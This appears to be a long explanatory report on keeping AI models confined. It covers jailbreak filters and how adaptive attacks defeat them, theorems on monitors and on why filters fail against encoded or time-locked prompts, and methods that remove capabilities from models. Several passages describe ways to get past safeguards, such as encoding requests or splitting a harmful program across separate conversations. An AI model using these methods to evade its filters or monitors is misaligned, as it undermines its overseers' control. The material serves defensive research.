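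Fable 5's filters also affected people testing the model. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI reported that several independent organisations could not evaluate it fully, and that on one benchmark a weaker model replaced it every time. A separate restriction on requests about developing advanced language models was at first invisible to users. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the filters. Users who know about a false alarm can at least rephrase the request or complain.

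### Another fallible model

The main objection to filters is that they add a second model that also makes mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to each defence got past all twelve published defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The twelve included several filters, and the researchers concluded that stacking more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. There are also mathematical limits on what any filter can detect.

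Unlike the model it guards, a filter returns only a score, so an attacker who fools it can get a message approved but can't make the filter write Python code. The attacker gets an off-topic answer only if the model's own training also fails. Suppose the filter misses 5% of off-topic requests and the model answers 5% of those it receives. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on only 0.25% of off-topic requests. However, their false alarms roughly add up, so if each wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, together they refuse nearly 2%.

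Two layers' mistakes are usually related, especially when an attacker is looking for messages that fool both. Companies can reduce the overlap by choosing layers that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

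Defenders of filters also argue that filters can work by making attacks difficult enough, even if some remain possible. Disguising a request to get past a filter can make the model's answer worse. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one jailbreak reduced a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. Logging and account bans make attacks harder still. AISI ran its automated attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after so many flagged requests. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't link hundreds of thousands of small variations on the same attack. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but it needed 40 times as much expert time to find one for biological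 misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

This reply is convincing for companies that know who their users are and have staff to investigate them. It is weaker for a restaurant that lets anyone chat without an account, because the restaurant has nobody to ban. Bans also do more to prevent people from discovering a jailbreak than from using it later. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak may need only a few messages, and AISI's jailbreaks worked on questions that it had not used to develop them. But a free Python program is worth very little to most people, who can get one from a general chatbot, so a topic filter that takes an hour to beat will stop nearly all of them. A harm filter may face attackers who are willing to spend months.

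### Filters and denylists

A harm filter is a denylist that a model learns from examples. The denylists in vm2, the JavaScript sandbox, matched exact names, so a program could escape by loading a similar module under a name the list omitted. A harm filter can recognise a forbidden request even in words that nobody listed. The filters that Sharma and colleagues built stopped most attacks of kinds held out of the training data. Harm filters are also harder to study than vm2's public code, since outsiders usually learn only whether the filter blocked an attempt.

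Filters on AI models need quite similar maintenance. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way to get past Fable 5's computer security filters and have the model identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained filter now blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic expects people to find other techniques and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It therefore has its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold still reaches nothing dangerous. The maintainers of vm2 had no such margin, because one missed module could give an attacker control of the whole host.

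That margin makes each repair more disruptive for legitimate users. When vm2's maintainers added a module to their denylist, programs that never used that module were unaffected. But Anthropic's retrained filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, including requests from people who have never tried to get around it.

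## What can be proved about confining a general system

Past failures to confine software and chatbots do not prove that the next attempt must fail. A theorem can prove that failure is inevitable, but only for systems that meet its assumptions. Several theorems are relevant to confinement, and most prove less than a one-line summary suggests.

### Predicting what a program will do

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program existed, called *Halts*. A programmer could use it to write another program, *Contrary*, which takes the text of any program and uses *Halts* to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. *Contrary* then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When *Contrary* is given its own text, it loops if *Halts* reports that it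 will stop, and stops if *Halts* reports that it will loop. *Halts* is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints a poem. You could then test whether some other program stops by writing a new program that runs it silently and then prints a poem. The new program prints a poem exactly when the other one stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

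The theorem concerns what a program does, so it doesn't prevent a checker from testing whether the program's text contains a certain word. It rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every program. A checker can avoid the problem by rejecting some good programs, as the eBPF verifier in Linux does. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider give the example of a checker that accepts only programs that stop within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so the checker can try every possible input up to that length. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it rejects every good program that needs more steps.

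Both proofs also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. But even 1,000 bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 302 digits.

### Stopping a program in time

A monitor watches a program run and stops it just before a forbidden step, as firewalls and operating system kernels do. It avoids the halting problem because it doesn't have to predict everything the program will do. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

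The proof follows from what a monitor can observe. It observes one run of the program, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It observes only the past, and the program might end at any moment, so it can't allow a violation that a later step might correct. It also has to act after a finite number of steps. So if a run *s* breaks the rule, some finite beginning of *s* must already break it, and every other run with the same beginning must break it too.

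One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. One bit of memory is enough to enforce this rule on any program, however complicated.

A monitor can't enforce a rule that everyone eventually gets a turn, because no finite wait breaks it. It also can't precisely enforce a rule against leaking a secret. Whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the program would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor can't observe that run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the rule about reading and sending, but this also blocks harmless messages.

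The monitor must see every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be protected from tampering by it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. vm2's module lists failed for this reason. The need to stop the program also rules out enforcing some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds, because the monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by distinguishing the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

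Hamlen and colleagues corrected Schneider's result by showing that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They also explain how Schneider's result fits with Turing's. Proving in advance that a program will never write to the part of a disk that starts the computer is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor only has to wait until the program is about to write there and then block it.

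Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some rules that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues describe administrators who want untrusted programs to behave as if a secret file did not exist. A monitor would have to compare a program's behaviour with how it would have behaved without the file. A rewriting tool can change the program so that every directory listing omits the file, without determining whether the program would have reacted to it. PyPy's controller achieves something similar when it gives untrusted code an invented file system.

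### Opening a file and leaving the subject

The kernel can enforce the rule "never open this file" because a program can open a file only by sending the kernel a request that identifies it. A violation would happen at a definite moment, and the kernel can prevent it by refusing the request, whatever the program is for.

Rice's theorem rules out a general way to check, before a program runs, that it will never compute anything off-topic. While the program runs, a monitor can detect events such as system calls and messages, but nothing observable marks the point at which the program goes off-topic. The same multiplication in the program's memory could be part of a restaurant bill or of somebody's homework.

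A company can replace this rule with one about something observable, such as "never send a reply that the filter scores above 0.5". A monitor can enforce the new rule exactly, but Schneider's theorem doesn't guarantee that the filter's scores match what the company means by off-topic. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a match, because deciding whether a short message is a recipe doesn't require predicting what an arbitrary program will do. How often filters get such decisions wrong has to be measured by experiment.

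### Prompts that act as programs

A language model reads text and acts on it, so its prompt can serve as a program. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can compute anything computable given the right prompt. The prompt lists simple instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing a 0 or a 1, or jumping to another instruction depending on the current symbol. The transformer carries them out one at a time and records its steps in its output, which it can use to reconstruct the state of the tape.

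Qiu and colleagues constructed this transformer for the proof, so their result does not show that training would produce one like it. They also assumed exact arithmetic and an unlimited number of steps, and simplified how a transformer selects which earlier text to use.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows a similar result for a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It uses a Lag system, a list of rules for changing a string of symbols. At each step, the system looks at the first two symbols, finds the matching rule, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the string's first symbol. With suitable rules, a Lag system can imitate any computer. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules, then found a system prompt that made Gemini apply every rule correctly.

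*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) gives a newer version that needs only 1,857 rules, and Meta's Llama 4 applies them all. The proof checks the model on each rule. Every computation in the Lag system consists of applying these rules, so a model that gets each rule right, and always gives the same answer to the same input, gets every computation right.

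The finished system is quite different from a chatbot. Ordinary software stores the string, which can grow without limit, and repeatedly shows the model the system prompt and the next two symbols. The researchers also turned off the randomness that models usually use to choose tokens. A real chatbot has limited context and time, and one random mistake could ruin a long calculation.

Lewandowski and colleagues found that even models with random, untrained weights could apply all the rules. They trained two other networks to find a suitable code for the symbols and left the model unchanged. They conclude that training makes a model's computing power easier to use through ordinary language but isn't the source of that power. This suggests that fine-tuning a model to discuss only burritos would not remove its universality. But universality alone isn't very alarming, since even PowerPoint's animations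 form a weird machine that can imitate a computer.

The theorems also don't show that a customer can override a company's system prompt. When Lewandowski and colleagues tested Llama 4, they used the system prompt to direct the model to follow the rules, and they found the prompt's wording through an automated search. Universality doesn't give a model knowledge or authority either. Somebody has to supply the program in the prompt, and a model without tools can only produce text.

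Together with Rice's theorem, these results mean that no procedure can predict, for every prompt, what an idealised model will eventually write. This matters less for a real chatbot. Its replies have a maximum length, so a company can run the model and check each reply before sending it.

### Making an unlikely behaviour likely

Training can make a behaviour very rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied whether rarity is enough, using a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They score every sentence from −1 to 1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measure a model by the average score of what it writes. They then treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

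*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊.

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to a text, *P*₋ and *P*₊ are the probabilities its bad and good parts give to that text, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Good training makes α small.

A prompt changes the weights. If the bad part would have been more likely than the good part to produce the text of a prompt *s*, the prompt is evidence for the bad part, and the odds in its favour become

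α / (1 − α) × *P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*).

Wolf and colleagues assume that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets. When the bad part generates the prompt, each sentence multiplies the odds in favor of that part by at least *e*^β on average, where *e* is about 2.718 and β measures how different the parts are.

Suppose the odds start at one to a million and β is 1, so each sentence multiplies them by *e*. They are about 1 to 6,700 after five sentences, 1 to 45 after ten, and slightly better than even after fourteen. If training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, reaching even odds takes only seven more sentences.

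Even odds are not yet reliable bad behaviour. The theorem says that some prompt of length

(1/β) (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

brings the model's average score to within ε of the worst level that the framework guarantees for the bad part. With the same numbers and an ε of 0.1, this is about 18 sentences.

Under some further assumptions, a system prompt makes it harder for a user to get the model to misbehave, but a long enough user prompt can still overcome it. The length needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also increase the total amount the user has to write. If a company generates several replies and sends only the best, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of replies generated.

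### Whether a model is a mixture

Calling a model a mixture of a good part and a bad part assumes almost nothing, because any probability distribution can be split in two. The strong assumption is that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part. Popular summaries leave out this condition when they say that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a positive probability.

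A bot that ignores its prompt and replaces one sentence in a million, at random, with a line of poetry has a positive probability of writing poetry, but no prompt can raise that probability. The theorem doesn't apply to this bot because no fixed share of it would keep writing poetry sentence after sentence. It might also not apply to a model that refused more firmly the longer someone pushed, but it doesn't establish whether training can produce such a model.

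Unlike the random poet, real language models adjust to the text before them. Llama-3.3 was much more likely to answer plain off-topic questions after it had answered a disguised one, which is the kind of shift the theory predicts. Wolf and colleagues also tested their theory on Llama 2 models, using behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. They couldn't extract a bad part from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its output to prompt the original. For agreeableness, about three sentences were enough to make the original model behave badly too, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

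These results fit the theory, but the fine-tuned copy was a stand-in and may differ from anything inside the original model. None of the tests involved a chatbot leaving its subject. A less expected result was that the parts seemed about five times easier to tell apart in the model trained for good behaviour than in the one with only pretraining. Such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

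The theorem applies to a model with fixed weights that someone influences only through text. A filter or a limit on tools can still prevent the harm. A cap on total conversation length might also help, although the Llama 2 results suggest it would have to be very short. The theorem also requires α to be greater than zero, so it does not cover a model that can't show the behaviour at all.

### Judging text by its meaning

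In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) look for limits on filters that judge what a text means. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no filter can predict what every program does. If a model's reply is a program, deciding whether it is harmful may require such a prediction. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because replies and computers are finite. But virus scanners have the same task, and they still miss some malicious programs after decades of work.

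They also argue that codes can force a filter to block everything or nothing. Suppose a filter permits reply A and forbids reply B, but a user and the model share a code in which A stands for B. To that user, A has the same content as B. If the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read, and must block everything that could carry forbidden content, it has to block A as well. The same is true of every other permitted reply.

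This proof assumes that the model can apply any code it receives. In 2023 models often made mistakes doing this, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run programs to make the assumption more realistic. The proof also requires a filter that never misses, so a company that can tolerate a few misses doesn't face an all-or-nothing choice. The strict result covers only filters that check the reply alone. A filter that also checks the request may detect the user setting up the code, which is one reason to check both together, as Anthropic's newer filter does.

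A system that can only choose between two permitted replies can still send a message, because each choice conveys one bit. Lampson's example of a service that encodes data in its bill worked the same way. The channel is very slow, though, since a text of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 replies, and a company can limit how many replies one person gets.

In practice, harmless parts that combine into something harmful are more worrying than the codes. A dangerous program may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. If someone asks for each function in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one conversation at a time can correctly approve every reply and still let that person obtain all the parts of the program. Making the filter more accurate doesn't help, because each approval was already correct.

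This method works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how to put them together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that supplies single letters doesn't help, because the user must already know the whole text to arrange them. The risk is greatest when the parts are hard to produce but easy to combine. The method matters less for keeping a restaurant's bot on its subject, because answers about burritos can't be combined into a Python program.

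One solution is to allow only requests and replies from an approved list. The model then becomes a large lookup table, and in principle the company could check every combination of entries. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this could be far too expensive and would remove much of a language model's usefulness. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with controls on who can use a model and what the model can access.

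### Filters weaker than the model

Companies usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no significantly faster filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof starts with a program that writes ordinary prompts, using random numbers to choose between words. Ball and colleagues replace those numbers with an encrypted request that looks just as random, so the resulting text reads like an innocent prompt. They then construct a model that recovers the numbers from the text, works out the key and carries out the hidden request. The filter can't decrypt the request because working out the key takes longer than the filter is able to run.

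The delay comes from a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to compute

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which means squaring a number *t* times and keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime numbers whose product is *n* and can use them to shorten the calculation. If *t* is a billion and *n* has 2,048 bits, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

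The proof also assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message, which they would not if users could only choose from a menu of ten requests.

Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and attacker share a secret key, even a polynomial-time filter more powerful than the model can fail. Polynomial time means that the filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The same is true if they use a public key that the filter also has. For filters on replies, Ball and colleagues prove that any model has a counterpart whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's replies. The harm depends on a hidden puzzle that cannot be solved in a reasonable time.

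### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

All these proofs assume that certain calculations are hard. The main theorem assumes that nobody can shortcut the repeated squaring without knowing the factors of *n*. To hide many prompts with a short key, the shared-secret version needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The public-key version needs secure public-key encryption.

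In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026) refuted conjectures about two other standard problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, with slightly faster algorithms. In it, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof produced by an Anthropic model. Ball and colleagues don't assume any of these conjectures. One-way functions only require that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse them, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are faster than exponential but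 not polynomial. Factoring algorithms faster than exponential have also existed for decades, and cryptographers choose *n* large enough to allow for them.

So the refutations don't directly undermine the theorems, though they could weaken particular ciphers whose designers relied on stronger assumptions. A proof that P equals NP would undermine the theorems, because it would rule out one-way functions and give a polynomial-time way to factor *n*. Whether P equals NP remains an open question. A large quantum computer could also factor *n* and break the squaring puzzle. Researchers have based other time-lock puzzles on lattice problems, which may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues' detailed construction uses squaring.

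The proof's reliance on an artificial model is a more important limitation than its reliance on cryptography. Ball and colleagues show that there are models that no weaker filter can protect, but not that any company has trained one. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but it is weaker support for their conclusion that external filters can't make a model safe, because a filter may work well on the models people use.

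The theorems also do not cover filters that use the model's internal state. A probe, for example, might detect a hidden request once the model has decoded it, but the proofs neither guarantee this nor rule it out. Filtering replies is easier when the forbidden content is obvious, as Python code usually is in a reply about lunch. Ball and colleagues say that reply filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

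## Models that lack the other abilities

A prompt can't bring out an ability that a model doesn't have. If refusal training or a filter fails, a model that knows Python might write it, but a model that never learned Python still can't. Similarly, a program in the original BPF language can't open a file because the language has no instruction for doing so.

Developers can train a small model for a single task. With a larger model, they can leave a subject out of the training data, try to remove it after training, or confine it during training to a part of the model that they can later delete.

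### Small models for one task

Suppose a company wants to sort survey responses into 16 subjects. Its developers collect several thousand responses and label each one by subject. They take a small language model such as RoBERTa, which turns text into a list of numbers, and add a layer that converts those numbers into a score for each subject. They train the model until the right subject usually gets the highest score. If somebody asks the finished classifier for a Python program, it can only return one of the 16 labels.

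RoBERTa learned from a large amount of general text, so its weights probably still contain information about many other subjects. That information does no harm here because the classifier cannot output it. The form of the output limits what the model can do, as does its training.

Small models are also good value for this kind of work. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) compared a small trained model, RoBERTa, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on survey responses at Walmart. RoBERTa scored 96% on F1, a measure that counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5. In the first experiments, RoBERTa processed 10,000 responses in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took six hours. The best system used both models and scored 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence about current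 ones.

The price difference will probably last longer. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that small trained models cost $7 to $11 per million requests when sorting encyclopedia entries into fixed categories, while prompted general models cost $463 to $2,702 and did no better. On film reviews, all the systems were between 92.7% and 96.5% accurate, so the choice of model affected price far more than accuracy.

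These figures qualify Forrester analyst Kate Leggett's remark that small single-subject models are the most expensive option. Such models are cheap to run, but somebody has to label thousands of examples and build a separate model for each task. A general model needs only a few examples in its prompt.

### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A bot that writes its own replies needs more than a set of labels. To keep such a bot from learning a subject, developers can remove that subject from its pretraining text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

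The researchers first used another language model to list telltale terms from about 24,000 specialised documents. They then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

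The researchers' multiple-choice test could overstate what a model knew, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they performed as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

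The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after training. Circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on forbidden requests, quickly stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing time, since the collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

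This durability matters most for companies that publish their models' weights, because outsiders can then fine-tune the models. A restaurant's customers can only send prompts to its chatbot. When the researchers attacked their models only through prompts, filtering and circuit breakers worked about equally well.

Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. When researchers included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well because they could still understand the text. A filtered model with a search tool could also look up what it never learned. Adding circuit breakers made the filtered models much worse at using such passages, though no combination of defences stopped every attack. The weakness is less serious because a person who can supply the text usually has the information already.

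Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude without any specific knowledge. If they are right, the ability to write Python is a better candidate for filtering than the ability to write poetry, because poetry consists mostly of ordinary words.

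### Filtering single words

Discarding whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless document may contain a few forbidden sentences. OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early models, on English documents, and it learned some French from the occasional quotation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained a classifier to mark medical tokens. During pretraining, they either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank.

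After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. After whole documents were removed instead, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, which is close to medicine, but had no noticeable effect on its knowledge of other subjects.

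The filtered models still answered questions about medicine. One wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". A company that removes a subject therefore still has to train its model to refuse questions about it, or customers will get confident but wrong answers. This training was easier after token filtering, because the model only had to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused anything else. Models trained with whole documents removed learned the distinction badly and also refused many ordinary requests.

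### Why unlearning often hides an ability

Filtering requires training a model from scratch, which few companies can afford. Unlearning changes a finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should retain, then adjusts the weights to make its predictions worse on the first set and keep them good on the second. The simplest method reduces

*L* = *L*(retain) − *L*(forget),

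where each term on the right measures the model's prediction errors on one set. Other methods make the model as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text, or push its activations in a random direction.

After unlearning, a model may fail every question about the subject and still contain most of what it knew. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. This is the best result that unlearning through a model's outputs could achieve. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

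They also trained a third model, from random weights, to copy the English model's outputs. It learned Korean as slowly as the English model. All three models had behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so no test of their answers would have shown which one still had traces of Korean.

This suggested a remedy based on distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). Companies already use distillation to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to the teacher, then distilled it into a student with random weights. The student learned the permitted skills but not the ones that unlearning had hidden, because those no longer appeared in the teacher's outputs. These students relearned the forbidden subject much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning.

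Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. If θ stands for the teacher's weights and *N* for random numbers, the student starts with the weights

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0 the student is an exact copy, and when α and β are both 1 it starts completely afresh. A larger α makes the removal more durable but the repair more costly. In tests on language and arithmetic, the strongest setting was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

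The results were less impressive on Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. Removal became more durable, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too briefly, on text amounting to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that existing unlearning methods gave too little protection to models whose weights a company plans to publish. They propose altering the model in advance so that later training on a forbidden subject has little effect. Their method resisted such training better than ordinary unlearning did.

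### Cutting an ability out

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that a model's skills are often not stored in separate groups of neurons, so a developer can't always remove cookery and keep Python by deleting neurons. They trained small networks on two families of puzzles, then pruned the neurons that mattered least for one family. Even after pruning as many neurons as they could without losing the first skill, they could often recover part of the second. Results varied widely between networks. Extra training that penalised unnecessary connections separated the skills in these small networks.

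They also pruned Llama 3.2, a Meta model with about a billion weights, to specialise it in Python code. Pruning followed by some further training produced a better small model than training one from scratch or distilling one with the same amount of data. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so they found no distinct set of Python neurons. They did not test what else the pruned model could do, so it may have kept abilities unrelated to Python.

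*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the more encouraging finding that some abilities depend on a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use, and that switching those heads off damages the ability. However, the study aimed to locate abilities, and a damaged ability may return with training, as unlearned ones do.

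Developers can avoid the search by deciding in advance where a model will store a subject. Training computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking parts of the gradient depending on the text. They add extra neurons to a new model and train it on all the text, but when a text belongs to the forbidden subject, they update mostly or only the extra neurons. After training, they delete those neurons and train the model briefly on permitted text to repair the damage.

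Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on children's stories, forbidding any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When some of the forbidden stories had no label, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than filtering did. A filter lets an unlabelled forest story through, and the whole model learns from it. With routing, the extra neurons already help to predict forest stories, so the rest of the model has less left to learn from the unlabelled ones. They call this effect absorption. Routing also made the model worse at the permitted stories, and more so when they routed a larger share of the text.

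### Anthropic's removable modules

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since reduced that cost. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles about biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched those weights off so the model would learn to work without them. Deleting the reserved weights after training removed more biology knowledge than leaving out the biology articles did, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain some biology. The method needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Fine-tuning took 92 million tokens to restore the lost knowledge, compared with 13 million for a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning.

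A smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories measured absorption. The model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish, but the part that remained after deletion had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about one million tokens.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once, in work by the company AE Studio with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. If *h* is the input to a layer's main block of neurons, the output is

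*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*),

where *E*₁ is the general part, which always runs, and the others are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the deployer wants that subject and 0 if not. The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run therefore produced 16 possible models, and filtering would have needed a separate run for each.

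Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and the modules added at most 10% to the neurons in use. Roland and colleagues scored each method by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict equally well, so a score of 1 means that nothing is missing. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM lowered the score on removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering lowered it only to 0.85.

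A score of 0.60 means that, on average, the model still predicted texts on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Much of any scientific paper is ordinary English, which a model learns from other texts. In tests on models of up to five billion weights, the share of ability removed grew with model size, although Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

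Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Gradient routing itself has worked on larger models when applied during fine-tuning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used it on a model with 32 billion weights.

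### Skills that depend on other skills

Some narrow skills may be hard to learn without broader ones, which could be a problem for keeping a model narrow by training it only on, say, restaurant orders. Michaud and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a network reads a string of ones and zeros and determines whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four small tasks used four positions each, and a large task used all 16.

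Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the large one within two billion examples, but none of the 40 trained on the large task alone did. A network that has learned the small tasks only needs to combine four answers, while one trained only on the large task has to find a pattern across 16 positions at once. The narrow training data fully defined the task but lacked the easier steps.

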